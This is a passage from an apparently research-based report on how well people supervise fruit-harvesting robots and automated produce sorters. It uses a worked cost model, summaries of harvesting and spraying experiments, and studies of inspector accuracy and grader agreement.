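Bechar and colleagues solved the model numerically for a range of cases. Having the person mark every target without the robot was never the best arrangement in these cases. The robot alone was best when its sensitivity exceeded the person's. In general, a person and a robot together did better than the best a person could do alone.

Oren and colleagues looked more closely at the cost of time and actions, with 1,000 objects, 5-second decisions and 2-second actions as their standard settings. Manual work was again never the best arrangement. The person's decision time had the most influence on which arrangement was best. The robot alone was always best in tasks that prioritised avoiding false alarms when 10% of the objects were targets and each decision took 8 seconds or more.

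That last result arises because a robot with a suitably strict criterion makes few false alarms, so a person checking its decisions spends hours looking at objects that need no correction. All of these results come from simulations, and some of the values for human performance go back to an experiment on melon images, so the overall pattern is a better guide to any particular farm than the exact numbers.

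### A worked example

Suppose a robot examines 1,000 fruit, half of them ripe. Every outcome has a weight of 50, a person's time costs 2,000 an hour in the same units, and each robot action costs 2. Working alone, the robot picks 85% of the ripe fruit and 10% of the unripe fruit.

An independent approver approves 98% of the robot's correct marks and 20% of its wrong ones, finds 60% of the ripe fruit the robot missed, and wrongly adds 1% of the unmarked unripe fruit. A deferential approver approves 99% of the correct marks and 80% of the wrong ones, finds 10% of the missed fruit, and adds no unripe fruit. Both spend 5 seconds on each of the 1,000 fruit and another 2 seconds on each one they approve or add. The fractions in the table are averages.

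| | Robot alone | With independent approver | With deferential approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 425 | 461.5 | 428.25 |
| Misses | 75 | 38.5 | 71.75 |
| False alarms | 50 | 14.5 | 40 |
| Correct rejections | 450 | 485.5 | 460 |
| Value of the outcomes | 37,500 | 44,700 | 38,825 |
| Cost of robot actions | 950 | 952 | 937 |
| Cost of the person's time | 0 | 3,307 | 3,298 |
| Total value | 36,550 | 40,441 | 34,590 |

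The independent approver brings a net gain of about 3,890 and the deferential one a net loss of about 1,960, although they cost almost the same. The independent approver stops 40 wrong picks and finds 45 missed fruit, but also refuses 8.5 good picks and adds 4.5 bad ones. Each correction is worth 100, because it turns a loss of 50 into a gain of 50. The deferential approver stops 10 wrong picks and finds 7.5 missed fruit, too few to cover the cost of an hour and 39 minutes of work.

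More than half of the independent approver's corrections involve fruit the robot never marked. If the approver checked only the 475 marked fruit, the time would fall by almost half, but the net gain would drop to about 1,450.

The independent approver also takes the robot's marks into account. This person's sensitivity on marked fruit is about 2.9, and 89% of the marked fruit is ripe. Under those conditions, the best criterion passes about 24% of the robot's wrong marks, so the independent approver's 20% is close to ideal. The deferential approver passes 80% of the wrong marks, which is more than leniency alone would explain. Someone with a sensitivity of 2.9 could confirm 99% of the right marks while passing only 28% of the wrong ones, so the deferential approver is hardly using the evidence at all.

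These results depend considerably on decision time. The independent approver would break even at 12 seconds per decision and the deferential one at about 1.5 seconds. The 5 seconds assumed for the deferential approver is probably too long, since someone who mostly agrees with the robot is likely to decide quickly. A quick deferential approver would lose the grower less money, but would still let through 40 of the 50 wrong picks.

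How the person responds matters less. If the independent approver pressed a button only to cancel a mark or add a fruit, there would be 98 presses instead of 476. That would save about 420, on top of the 3,890, but a distracted supervisor would then accept all the robot's marks by default.

With a better robot, even the careful approver can be a waste of money. Suppose the robot picks 95% of the ripe fruit and 2% of the unripe, and the independent approver performs exactly as before. That leaves only 25 misses and 10 false alarms to correct, and the approver's mistakes cancel more than half of the benefit. The net loss is about 2,460. This robot's sensitivity is 3.7, well above the person's, so the result agrees with Bechar and colleagues' finding that such a robot should work alone.

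Rare targets can have the same effect. If only 10% of the fruit were ripe, the original robot, with a sensitivity of 2.3 and β at 9, would pick about 58 of the 100 ripe fruit and 16 of the 900 unripe ones. The independent approver would lose about 160 at 5 seconds per decision and about 1,830 at 8 seconds. The weights here are equal, so this isn't the task Oren and colleagues simulated, but it may explain why they found that slow checks of rare targets aren't worthwhile.

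The equal weights also overstate the approver's benefit when a later pass can collect the missed fruit. If finding a missed fruit or wrongly refusing a good one counts for only 20 instead of 100, the independent approver's net gain falls from about 3,890 to about 970.

### When the robot or the person changes

The model uses fixed rates for the supervisor, so it leaves out fatigue and deference that grows with use. A person who finds 60% of the missed fruit in the first half hour may find fewer in the fourth hour, but the model would still use 60%. If the approver in the example defers on some fruit and judges the rest independently, the check loses money once the deferential share passes two thirds. If that share rose steadily from zero to 100% over a season, the check would make a profit over the whole season but lose money in the final third. A grower who measured the profit in the first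 week would not know about the later loss.

The model also has no queue, so it counts only the seconds the person spends on a decision and not the time the robot waits. The worked example assumes that the person can recognise the robot's errors, but a supervisor who sees only the robot's image may not be able to.

Tkach, Bechar and Edan (2011), in *Switching Between Collaboration Levels in a Human–Robot Target Recognition System*, dealt with part of this problem by letting the level of collaboration change during the work. Their algorithms form a closed-loop controller, which keeps adjusting the system based on how it performs. When the environment, the robot or the person changes, the controller can switch to the level of collaboration that now has the highest value. In the worked example, it would keep the independent approver while the robot picks 85% of the ripe fruit and 10% of the unripe,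 and remove the approver once the robot reaches 95% and 2%.

The team ran 200 simulations for each of a variety of target distributions, again with human values from the melon experiment. Switching improved performance, in some cases by more than 90%, though that is the top of the range and comes from simulated changes. Switching would be harder in an orchard, because the controller needs the current hit and false-alarm rates of both the robot and the person. Nobody knows those rates until someone checks which fruit were really ripe. Regular audits could supply them, but probably too slowly to catch a ten-minute lapse in a supervisor's attention.

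Frequent switching could also do some harm. A supervisor who comes back after an hour away has lost track of which trees are giving the robot trouble, and the model doesn't account for catching up.

Rysz and Mehta (2021), in *A risk-averse optimization approach to human-robot collaboration in robotic fruit harvesting*, observe that autonomous systems are brittle in situations they haven't learned to handle, which are common on farms. Their risk-averse model, which they apply to citrus, gives extra weight to bad outcomes instead of just maximising the average.

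Suppose the better robot in the worked example picks 95% of ripe fruit and 2% of unripe fruit on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth day glare changes those rates to 65% and 20%. Per 1,000 fruit, the independent approver loses the grower about 2,460 on a good day and gains about 14,130 on the bad one. This averages out to a loss of about 800 a day, so a grower who cares only about the average would do without the approver. A grower who has promised a supermarket that no delivery will be full of unripe fruit might be willing to pay 800 a day to avoid such a delivery.

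Bringing the approver in only on the bad day would cost even less, but someone would have to be able to tell that morning that it was the bad day. The robot's confidence scores may not reveal this, because a wrong decision can still get a high score when the camera misjudges colour in strong light. A person who checks a few dozen picks at the start of each session, and again when the light changes, would have a better chance of noticing the problem.

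## What happened when people supervised harvesting robots in experiments?

The model in the previous section depends on how many of a robot's mistakes a person corrects, and some of its figures for human performance trace back to an experiment that used pictures of melons. Researchers have run few such experiments since. Most were short, and several tested people on spraying or on aiming a robot's arm or camera rather than on deciding which fruit to pick.

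### Finding fruit in pictures

An early conference paper, *Human-Machine Collaboration for Melons Detection* (2000), compared four ways for a person and a robot to identify melons together. Collaboration reduced detection time by 20% and the number of operations by 40%. These reductions are presumably relative to a person marking every melon alone, since waiting for a person would be unlikely to make a robot faster.

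Bechar and Edan then tested human-robot collaboration on images taken in the field. According to Benos and colleagues, collaboration improved performance by 4% over a person alone and by 14% over the robot alone. If both are relative gains, the robot alone did about 91% as well as the person alone. The 14% gain matters most to a grower who already has a robot and is thinking of hiring a supervisor. But it is an overall figure, so it doesn't show whether people mainly cancelled the robot's false alarms or mainly found melons it had missed. It also reflects the robot vision of 2003, and a supervisor would add less to a better robot.

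In *An Experiment on Human-Robot Interaction in a Simulated Agricultural Task* (2020), Huang and colleagues had people and a robot share decisions about which strawberries were ready to harvest. In *Toward Robot Co-Labourers for Intelligent Farming*, Huang gives figures for 30 people, who each worked with two detectors in random order. The team called the detectors Robot F and Robot Y so that their real names wouldn't bias the participants. Robot F tended to mark things that weren't ripe strawberries, and Robot Y tended to overlook strawberries.

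| Average per person | Robot F | Robot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 52.7 | 36.5 |
| False alarms | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Misses | 29.0 | 43.0 |
| Total strawberries | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Interaction time (seconds) | 471.9 | 456.2 |

These counts probably describe the detectors, scored against each person's own answers, and not the joint result of person and robot. With a fixed answer key, the sum of correct detections and misses would have been the same for everyone, but it varied between people with a standard deviation of 14 to 15 strawberries. Robot F's correct detections and false alarms varied much less and by almost the same amount (standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.8), as expected if everyone saw the same 59 or so marks and disagreed about a few of them. Robot Y's counts fit this explanation less closely, and Huang doesn't state the scoring rule, so this remains an inference.

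If each person's answers define which strawberries are ripe, the person is right by definition and no detector could do better. This affects how to read Huang's conclusion that neither detector was more accurate than a human working alone. Both sessions also involved a robot, so they don't show whether people did better with one than without. Automation bias can't be detected from the counts either, because if someone wrongly accepted one of Robot F's marks, the mistake would appear in the table as a correct detection.

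Users preferred Robot F, and 29 of the 30 mentioned the difference between the two robots in interviews. On this reading of the counts, they had about 36 corrections to make with Robot F and 44 with Robot Y, but the time they took did not differ significantly. They spent between 5 and 6 seconds on each strawberry or false mark, close to the 7 seconds per check assumed in the previous section.

The preference for Robot F makes sense, because cancelling a visible mark is easier than finding a strawberry that has no mark. But Robot F may not suit the grower, because a supervisor who accepted every mark without looking would pick about 7 unripe berries with it and fewer than 1 with Robot Y. Robot F is the better choice only if the arm waits for approval and the supervisor checks the marks.

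Both detectors are now out of date. Based on the users' answers, Robot F found 65% of the strawberries and Robot Y found 46%, while the 2026 strawberry detector described earlier found 92%. The comparison is rough because the images differ, but a detector that missed only 8% of Huang's strawberries would leave about 6 for a person to add, instead of 29 or 43. Huang's users had something to correct every 10 to 13 seconds, which probably helped keep them attentive. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a supervisor would perform when mistakes are several minutes apart.

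### Choosing how to reach a pepper

People can also help a robot by choosing the direction from which it approaches a fruit. A sweet pepper may be visible from the front but hidden behind a leaf from the side, so a robot that approaches from the wrong direction loses sight of it. *Evaluation of approach strategies for harvesting robots* (Ringdahl, Kurtser and Edan, 2018) compared two solutions in a Belgian greenhouse. In one, a person standing in the aisle chose the best direction and the robot made a single attempt. In the other, the robot tried directions in a fixed order until one worked, up to a limit of three or five. The researchers considered having software choose the direction, but judged existing algorithms too slow and inaccurate.

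| | Person chooses one direction | Robot tries several |
|---|---|---|
| Peppers reached | 25 of 30 | 104 of 120 |
| Average time if reached (seconds) | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| Average time if not reached (seconds) | 10.0 | 21.6 |

The person's choice saved time, mostly because the robot gave up sooner on peppers it couldn't reach, but it didn't help the robot reach more of them. The saving averaged about 2.8 seconds per pepper across all the peppers. These times leave out how long the person spent choosing, because the clock started when the robot began to move. If the choice took 7 seconds, the person would spend more time than the robot saved.

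A simple rule also did nearly as well as the person at choosing the direction of approach. When the robot tried the front first and then the two sides, it averaged 14.4 seconds per pepper in one part of the trial and 16.4 in the other, compared with 12.8 and 16.3 when the person chose. Approaching from the front worked 74% of the time, so the person often had little to add.

The person couldn't have foreseen most of the failures either. Of the 115 failed attempts, 37% happened because the robot lost sight of the fruit, which an observer might have predicted by looking at the leaves. In the rest, the robot found no safe path or hit another pepper. The robot picked no fruit in this trial and ran at a quarter of its maximum speed, so a working harvester could fail in other ways.

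Ringdahl and colleagues also tested whether people could make the choice from pictures, as a remote supervisor would have to. They gave 13 people images of peppers and asked them to mark every direction from which the robot could reach each one. Four of the 13 had worked in greenhouses or on agricultural robots. For images of plastic plants in a laboratory, the researchers checked the answers against earlier robot trials. On average, 92% of the directions people marked were correct, but people found only 71% of the reachable directions. One person found 40%.

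The team concluded that people should rule out unreachable peppers and leave the choice of direction to the robot. People may not judge reachability well enough for this. If 60 of 100 directions were reachable, then at the average rates in the experiment, people would rule out about 54 directions, including 17 that the robot could have used. A pepper would be left behind only if someone ruled out all three of its directions, so the loss in peppers would be smaller. But the robot would never attempt those peppers, so nobody would learn of the mistake.

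Real plants were harder to judge. The team had no right answers for the greenhouse images, so it measured how far people agreed with one another using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.51 for the laboratory images and 0.22 for the greenhouse images. For the greenhouse images, it was 0.37 among experienced people and 0.15 among inexperienced people. With disagreement this wide, many of the answers must have been wrong, although agreement wouldn't have proved them right. A grower who relied on one remote supervisor would get decisions that another supervisor might often reverse.

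### Spraying a vineyard

Berenstein and Edan tested human-robot collaboration in the field with a vineyard sprayer (*Human-robot collaborative site-specific sprayer*, 2017). A remote operator and the robot identified targets together, and the robot sprayed only those targets instead of the whole row. The system used 50% less spray.

The saving shows that the arrangement can work outdoors, but it doesn't measure how well the operator caught errors. Selective spraying uses less material than spraying everything, even when a robot chooses the targets alone. A system that overlooked half the targets would save material too, but it would allow more disease or insect damage. Berenstein and Edan also considered the rates of correct and false detections, which are a better measure of the quality of the decisions than the volume of spray.

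In spraying, missing a target is probably worse than a false alarm, though the reverse is usually true in harvesting. A false alarm wastes only a little pesticide, but disease may spread before the sprayer returns to a missed target.

Other vineyard studies looked at the operator's controls. Benos and colleagues describe two sets of field and laboratory tests in which people drove a spraying robot remotely. People found the system more usable with several camera views, and cameras at the top rear of the robot and on its spraying tool made them more aware of its surroundings. Seeing more gives operators a better chance of spotting a mistake, but the findings don't include how many mistakes they spotted.

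### Working from a distance

A research project at Washington State University comes closest to remote supervision of fruit picking, but it hasn't yet reported how well the supervision works. In *CPS*, Luo proposes having remote operators help a robot find apples it can't identify and decide how to retrieve them. The system would record the operators' actions and use them to handle similar cases alone. The grant ran from October 2023 to September 2026.

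In the project poster *CPS Medium*, Luo, Karkee and colleagues (2024) gave a robot pick rate below 60% as one reason for involving people. In a later poster with the same title, Luo and colleagues had built a control interface with a joystick and virtual-reality glasses. They were collecting cases in which the robot overlooked apples or failed to pick them, but studies with human operators were still planned. The later poster also lists a 30% increase in harvest yield among the project's broader benefits, but reports no trial to support it.

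The poster *Development and Evaluation of an Untether Haptic Device for Remote Teleoperation* (May 2026) describes inflatable pouches that guide an operator to a fruit by pressing on their wrist. The team had not yet connected the device to a remotely controlled robot. Washington State University's *Inflatable fabric robotic arm picks apples* (2026) reports that a robotic arm takes about 25 seconds to pick an apple, but that result is not about supervision.

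The case for remote help may have changed during the project. In the 2025 trials reported in *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance*, about four in five attempts succeeded. This figure measures success per attempt rather than the share of all apples picked, so it doesn't directly replace the 60%. But it suggests that remote operators would spend less time on routine failures and more on hidden fruit, which may also be hard for them to see.

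A greenhouse study at Virginia Tech shows how much a blocked view can matter. In *Remote Human-Robot Interaction in Greenhouses via Virtual Reality* (Udekwe and Seyyedhasani, 2026), one operator steered a robot and its camera around 14 potted plants, looked for diseased leaves and judged whether each plant needed water. The operator took 3.3 to 8 seconds to inspect each leaf and reached 88% accuracy in detecting disease, but made the right watering decision for only 9 of the 14 plants.

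Nearly all the watering mistakes involved plants with dense foliage, because the leaves hid the soil from the camera. The operator was right about only one in six or so of these plants, but about every plant with broad, single leaves. With practice the operator inspected the dense plants faster but no more accurately. One operator and 14 plants are a very small sample, and the operator was not approving a machine's decisions. But the difference in accuracy between the plant types is large, and a supervisor asked to approve a strawberry behind a leaf would have the same difficulty.

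*Human vs. Teleoperated Robots in Vineyard Management* (Udekwe, Seyyedhasani and Qadri, 2025) compared a person on foot with a remotely controlled robot in a simulation. The simulated person finished disease treatment and yield surveys 43% to 48% faster, mainly because they walked at 1.4 metres a second and the robot moved at 0.9. The study had no human participants, and the researchers chose the rates at which the remote operator would miss diseased vines. The results are therefore evidence about travel time, not about how reliably a real operator would spot them.

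### Does collaboration always do best?

Benos and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of people working with agricultural robots and concluded that collaboration gave the best results "on all occasions", in performance, physical workload and time. The studies they list don't support a claim that strong.

The strawberry experiment neither supports nor refutes the claim, because it didn't compare a person working with a robot to a person working alone. The review's table lists the result only as a preference for robots that make more false alarms.

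In simulations built on the melon work, the robot sometimes did best alone, which contradicts the claim that collaboration works better on "all occasions". Benos and colleagues list these studies and note that the best level of collaboration depends on how sensitive the person and the robot are, which is also hard to reconcile with that claim.

A steering experiment outside harvesting is another counterexample. In *Human-robot collaboration for agricultural Robot guidance*, people directed a vehicle off-road, with or without the robot's help. When they steered by giving directions, the task took longer with the robot's help.

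The review is also inconsistent about whether collaboration saves time. Its abstract lists time among the improvements, but its discussion of target detection describes collaboration as increasing the time needed. The second description is probably a wording error, since both melon papers reported less time.

Many of the 32 studies couldn't have tested the claim. Some measured how accurately software recognised a worker's hand gestures, or how high a robot should be for a person to load it without straining their back. Thirteen were pure simulations, three combined simulation with an experiment, and four proposed design principles. Only eight compared the four arrangements, ranging from a person working alone to a robot working alone. Five of those eight were simulations of melon detection, and the vineyard sprayer was the only one tested in a field.

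The eight studies aren't independent of one another. The simulations take some of their figures for human performance from the 2003 melon experiment, so an unusual result there would affect all of them. Edan co-authored that experiment and several of the simulations, as well as the pepper and sprayer studies. Results from an unconnected team would add more confidence than another simulation from the same line of work.

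Benos and colleagues rated all 32 studies as high quality, but the rating didn't depend on whether a study compared supervised with unsupervised work. Their checklist covers other criteria, such as whether the participants represent the population and whether the measuring instrument is reliable. They also left out items they couldn't judge, so they rated each of the 13 pure simulations on five of the ten items.

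The reviewers acknowledge that some studies had weak samples, with the researchers themselves or a few university students as participants. Researchers who built a detector know which mistakes it tends to make, so they would probably catch more of them than a seasonal worker. Students may know the crop less well than farm staff and could miss errors that an experienced picker would notice. A grower can't tell from such samples whether the farm's own staff would do better or worse.

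In a separate review, *Human–robot collaboration systems in agricultural tasks*, Adamides and Edan (2023) found a similarly small field, with 27 projects in 21 years, most of them on harvesting and spraying. Their plan for future research included performance measures and experimental procedures.

### Errors caught over a full shift

None of these experiments measured how many of a robot's errors a supervisor caught over a full shift. Huang's users spent about 15 minutes in total with the two detectors, and Ringdahl and colleagues' observers answered a questionnaire with a dozen images. Participants were fresh and knew they were in a test. Supervisors four hours into a shift could do much worse, but no harvesting study has measured the difference.

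The missing experiment would be slow to run because errors are rare. A robot that picks a fruit every 6 seconds and gets 1 pick in 160 wrong, like the strawberry robot in the riper row described earlier, would make fewer than 4 wrong picks an hour, or about 30 in an eight-hour shift. If its supervisor caught 80% of them in the first hour and 60% in the last, researchers would need about 80 errors from first hours and another 80 from last hours to detect the decline reliably by the usual statistical standards. Collecting that many would take more than 20 shifts.

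Supervising several robots at once would produce errors faster, but it would also make the job busier and perhaps less monotonous. In any setup, researchers would have to establish independently which fruit were ripe. If they relied on the supervisor's answers, as Huang appears to have done, they would count every error the supervisor overlooked as a correct pick.

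## How well can people judge produce on a sorting line?

Researchers have studied produce inspectors since at least the 1950s, much longer than they have studied supervisors of harvesting robots. An inspector watches fruit pass on a belt and removes what shouldn't be there, much like someone who rechecks an automated sorter's output. The machine's earlier decision doesn't make a blemish easier to see, so an inspector's unaided performance is a reasonable guide to the best a supervisor could do by eye at the same speed.

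### Finding a defect on a moving belt

Pasternak, Lidror and Engel (1989), in *The effect of the incidence of defect on orange inspection time*, ran 188 tests in an Israeli packing house, each with 1,000 oranges. An expert sorted the fruit beforehand, and the team marked it with a fluorescent dye so that ultraviolet light would show which defective oranges the inspectors had missed. The four inspectors were experienced and didn't know they were being tested. Conditions were good, with lighting close to the recommended level and no tests in the first or last two hours of the working day.

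In each test, the inspectors had to remove all the defective oranges. Half of these had serious defects, which made them unfit for sale even as second-class fruit, and the other half had slight defects, which only kept them out of the better classes.

| Inspection time per orange (seconds) | Serious defects removed | Slight defects removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 46% | 14% |
| 0.41 | 59% | 21% |
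| 0.58 | 60% | 25% |
| 0.83 | 72% | 38% |

Even at the slowest setting, the inspectors left more than a quarter of the serious defects and most of the slight ones on the belt. A glance lasts about a third of a second, so they had time for two or three glances per orange at most. Two inspectors worked at each table, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the viewing time per orange counts one inspector or both, so that figure is less certain than the percentages of defects missed.

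Pasternak and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, based on the idea that people search at random:

share of defects missed = A × e^(−B × t)

Here t is the inspection time in minutes per 1,000 oranges. A is 0.762 for serious defects and 0.958 for slight ones, and B is 0.0784 and 0.0267 respectively. In a random search, a glance may land on a patch the inspector has already examined, so inspectors find fewer new defects with each extra second. They needed up to four times as long to find slight defects as serious ones. The curve fits the tested range well, but it can't be right for very short times, because it implies that inspectors would remove 24% of the serious defects without looking.

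A sorter that removes most of the serious defects leaves people with the slight ones, which they are worst at finding. At 0.83 seconds per orange, the inspectors removed about 55% of defects when serious and slight ones were equally common. If nine in ten of the remaining defects were slight, the same inspectors would remove only about 41%. After a packing plant installs a better sorter, its inspectors could therefore catch a smaller share of the defects they see, even though they are working as well as before.

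The share of defective fruit, which ranged from 10% to 50%, had no measurable effect on the proportion of defective fruit the inspectors caught. But it did affect the fruit they accepted. If 10% of the incoming oranges were defective, about 5% of the accepted ones would be too, and if 50% were defective, almost a third would be. A good sorter makes far fewer mistakes than that, and results from other fields suggest that people miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare.

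The inspectors seldom made the opposite mistake of rejecting good fruit, which made up only 4% of their rejects on average. An orange that an inspector pulls off the belt is therefore very probably defective, but one left on the belt may not have been examined. Similarly, a supervisor who watches a sorter's accepted fruit and raises no objection may not have examined all of it.

### Layout, defect types and light

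In *Ergonomics for Improving Visual Inspection at Fruit Packinghouses*, Prussia and Meyers (1989) tested people with simulated fruit and found that inspection was 23% more accurate when the fruit came straight towards the inspector than when it passed from side to side. The Israeli inspectors stood on opposite sides of their table, so the fruit probably passed them from side to side.

Prussia and Meyers also measured detectability with signal detection theory. At the throughputs they selected, people did best with four rows of fruit, a belt moving at 0.095 to 0.126 metres a second, and 250 to 333 items a minute. The speed at which the fruit spun had much less effect than the belt speed or the number of rows. These settings are a good starting point for designing an inspection table, but they don't guarantee good inspection. They allow 0.18 to 0.24 seconds per item, and at 0.22 seconds the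 Israeli inspectors caught fewer than half of the serious defects. The slowest research sorter described earlier worked at a similar pace, handling four apples a second.

Fruit has to turn so that sorters can see defects on the underside. In 1958 the US Department of Agriculture studied apple sorting in Washington State. On roller tables, an apple three inches across took 2.2 seconds to turn once when the fruit moved at 25 feet a minute. On a plain belt, sorters had to turn each apple by hand. On one type of roller table, apples hid parts of their neighbours. Marking out lanes, making the forward speed adjustable and giving each sorter a chute for rejected fruit let people sort 10% to 46% more apples an hour on the best of the existing tables. A plant that adds a checking station after its optical sorter would probably gain from similar changes.

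Sorters in the same study could scan several apples at once when blemishes were uncommon, because a bad apple stood out among good ones. Once more than 35% of the apples were defective, they had to judge each one separately. A side lane for fruit that a machine classifies with low confidence would contain a high share of defects, so its supervisor couldn't rely on scanning several pieces at once.

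Graders also miss more defects when they have more types to look for. Malcolm and DeGarmo (1953), in *Visual Inspection of Products for Surface Characteristics in Grading Operations*, tested graders with cylinders, ellipsoids and spheroids instead of real produce. Detection fell by 3% for each additional type of defect, according to *Comparison of Instrumental and Manual Inspection of Clingstone Peaches* (Slaughter, Crisosto and colleagues, 2006). If that held over a long list, someone who found 80% of defects when looking for one type would find 53% when looking for ten if the 3% means percentage points, or 61% if it means a share of what remains. These figures are only rough, but they support giving a supervisor a short list, such as rot and open wounds, and leaving colour to the machine.

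Bad lighting can cause errors that look like carelessness. AgResearch Magazine's *Fruit Sorters Need More Light* describes packing-house managers who couldn't understand why their staff kept passing defective cherries as top grade. The lamps were dim, and their light bounced off white uniforms, a white belt and steel tables. After researchers recommended darker surroundings and brighter lamps with a broader range of wavelengths, experienced sorters became more accurate and were less tired at the end of the day.

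Warm light makes brown damage easier to see on most produce, while cooler light is better for spotting green skin on potatoes. Dark produce needs twice as much light as pale produce, and sorters aged about 50 or over need roughly twice as much as those in their twenties. A supervisor working from a screen can't correct for any of this by moving a lamp, because the lights inside the machine have already determined how the fruit looks.

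More time helps people search, but it may not help them decide. If the orange curve held at 7 seconds per fruit, the time assumed earlier for a check, inspectors would remove nearly all the serious defects and 96% of the slight ones. But 7 seconds is more than eight times the longest inspection time tested, and the curve assumes that anyone who sees a defect will judge it correctly. Slaughter and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris in which people were less accurate with more complex items even when they had unlimited time. *Visual Inspection of Casting Surfaces*, which concerns metal parts, reports that training people to scan in a regular pattern increased the share of the surface they examined, but telling acceptable surfaces from unacceptable ones remained a problem.

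### What an inspector can't see

Some qualities have no visible sign. The OECD's *Guidelines on Objective Tests* (2018) lists produce whose international standards set measured limits for sugar (apples, kiwifruit, melons and table grapes), dry matter (avocados) or juice content (citrus). Checking a sorter's sugar estimate for a melon usually means cutting the melon open, so a supervisor can check only a sample.

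California's official inspection of canning peaches can miss immature fruit. Peaches for canning lose their skin, so their grade depends on the colour of the flesh. The inspector slices 6.4 millimetres off one side, or twice that for some very early varieties, and compares the flesh with a coloured plastic disc. In ordinary inspections, though, inspectors cut only the peaches that look immature from the outside, so an immature peach that looks mature passes without anyone seeing its flesh. Automated sorting has the same weakness if the machine's confidence score determines which fruit a person examines.

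Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs in the Transition of Apple Harvesting Methods* that many bruises are hard to see at harvest and turn brown only after a short holding period or cold storage. Images taken at many wavelengths show bruised apples still changing two weeks later. They conclude that inspecting fruit in the field or straight after harvest can't reveal the full damage from a harvesting method. A supervisor who approves a robot's bin on the day of picking therefore knows little about how gently the robot handled the fruit, and the same limit applies to hand-picked apples.

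People help most on a sorting line where their weaknesses differ from the machine's. Caulton (2011), in *An investigation into apple inspection in colour space*, noted that most automated apple inspection used infrared images and struggled with certain defects, while human inspectors saw every side of the apple in turn. Newer sorters use more kinds of sensor and probably miss fewer defects, but a person at the belt may still catch some that they miss.

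A remote supervisor who sees only the camera's pictures is likely to catch fewer defects than a person who can handle the fruit. Suppose a sorter passes 100 defective apples, and a person handling them would catch 70. If half of the defects are on parts of the surface that the camera never photographed, the remote supervisor would catch about 35. More training wouldn't raise that number above 50. The supervisor also wouldn't notice the missed defects, because a defective apple looks sound when the picture shows only its undamaged side.

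Remote viewing can work well if someone is there to handle the fruit. According to *Standardization and Inspection*, some USDA inspectors use digital cameras to consult produce experts in Washington. An inspector on site can turn the fruit over, cut it or take another picture when the expert asks. A packing plant could copy this by having remote supervisors send doubtful fruit to a colleague beside the line.

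### How often do graders agree?

Two trained people may grade the same defect differently, even when it is in full view. According to the USDA's apple study, this is because most of the colour and blemish standards in Washington's grading rules were matters of degree. A blemish lowered the grade only if it was serious enough, and no clear line separated one grade from the next. Many apples could therefore go into either of two grades, depending on who was sorting.

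*Grading of Mushrooms Using a Machine Vision System* (1994) measured how often two inspectors disagreed when judging white mushrooms on colour, shape, the cut of the stem and whether the veil under the cap had opened. They disagreed on 14% to 36% of their judgements. The researchers counted 8% to 56% of the vision system's judgements as errors, depending on the feature, with an average of about 20%. On average, the machine differed from the inspectors about as much as they differed from each other.

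Graders are also inconsistent when they judge the same produce twice. De Busscher, Paulus and Schrevens built computer models that imitated expert graders of horticultural products but got 35% to 40% of the test items wrong. The experts were about equally unreliable when they regraded the same items, and different graders disagreed with each other about as much. The models also showed that each grader gave different weight to different features. Paulus and Schrevens also had quality assessors grade apples repeatedly and linked their answers to measurements of colour, shape and size. This approach can separate a grader who is inconsistent from one who consistently applies a different standard. A packing plant would handle the two differently, because the second grader needs only an agreed standard.

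Agreement can be much higher when the question has a clear answer. The *Tomato Multi-Angle Multi-Pose Dataset for Fine-Grained Phenotyping* (2025) reports that experts marking parts of tomato plants reached "almost perfect agreement" on the usual statistical scale, and that they differed mostly over where one part ended and the next began. Deciding whether something is a leaf is easier than deciding whether a tomato is ripe enough, because the second decision depends entirely on where the boundary between ripe and unripe is set.

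Standards are meant to make that boundary visible. Under the USDA tomato standard, a tomato is "Red" only if more than 90% of its surface shows red, and a chart of twelve photographs illustrates the colour classes. This should help, although a grader on a moving line still has to estimate the 90% by eye. For other defects, the boundary is a commercial choice. The Australian mango industry's *Mango quality assessment manual* illustrates several levels of severity for common defects and lets the customer decide which level is acceptable in each grade, so whether a grader should accept a particular mango can depend on the buyer.

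### Agreement with an expert is not accuracy

Developers often test a sorting machine by comparing its grades with an expert's. *Fruit Ripeness Classification* (2022), a survey of the field, says the "ground truth" for ripeness generally comes from a person looking at the fruit, a process it calls highly subjective. A high score then means that the machine grades fruit much as that person does.

Wang, Yen and colleagues (2026) describe a machine that sorts smoked sausages by colour in *The Sensor Modules of a Dedicated Automatic Inspection System*. Four quality specialists at a Taiwanese food company voted on the colour of 180 sausages, and the researchers used measurements of those sausages to set the machine's thresholds. In three blind tests of 150 sausages each, the machine's results matched the judgments of the company's specialists for 96.0%, 95.3% and 97.3% of the sausages, an average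 of 96.2%.

Across the three rounds, the machine's classifications differed from the specialists' on 17 of 450 sausages. The study counts all 17 as the machine's errors, but some may have been the specialists', since the study attributes such cases partly to the limits of human vision near a threshold. The specialists could also have been wrong about some of the other 433, because the machine would have learned the same mistake from them. The tests included six sausages per round that the specialists found ambiguous, but these had their own category, so the machine was marked correct whenever it also classified them as uncertain.

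The result is still useful to a company that trusts its specialists, because the machine imitates their grading in less than two seconds per sausage, while one specialist can inspect only about 150 a day. The result doesn't show that customers would agree with the grades, or that the colour reflects how well the sausages were smoked.

The orange results have a milder form of the same problem. An expert decided in advance which oranges had slight defects, and the inspectors may have noticed some of those blemishes but considered them acceptable. Part of the low catch rate for slight defects could therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as a defect. This explanation is much less plausible for the serious defects.

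In the peach study, Slaughter and colleagues measured 13,140 peaches with instruments and compared the results with the official inspectors' grades. The instrument results matched the inspectors' grades for maturity 83% of the time. For firmness, which the inspectors judged by touch, an instrument that taps the fruit matched their grades 83% of the time, compared with 78% for the traditional instrument, which pushes a probe into the flesh. This is probably because tapping and touching both depend on how springy a peach is, while the probe measures the force at which the flesh gives way. Matching the inspectors more often doesn't make the tapping instrument a better guide to how well a peach will can.

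Percentage agreement can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. The inspectors called only 531 of the peaches, or 4%, soft. A machine that called every peach firm would agree with them 96% of the time and never find a soft one. An instrument that correctly classifies 83% of both soft and firm peaches finds about 440 of the soft ones, but it also calls about 2,140 firm ones soft. It agrees with the inspectors less often, 83% of the time, but it is the only one of the two that a cannery could use.

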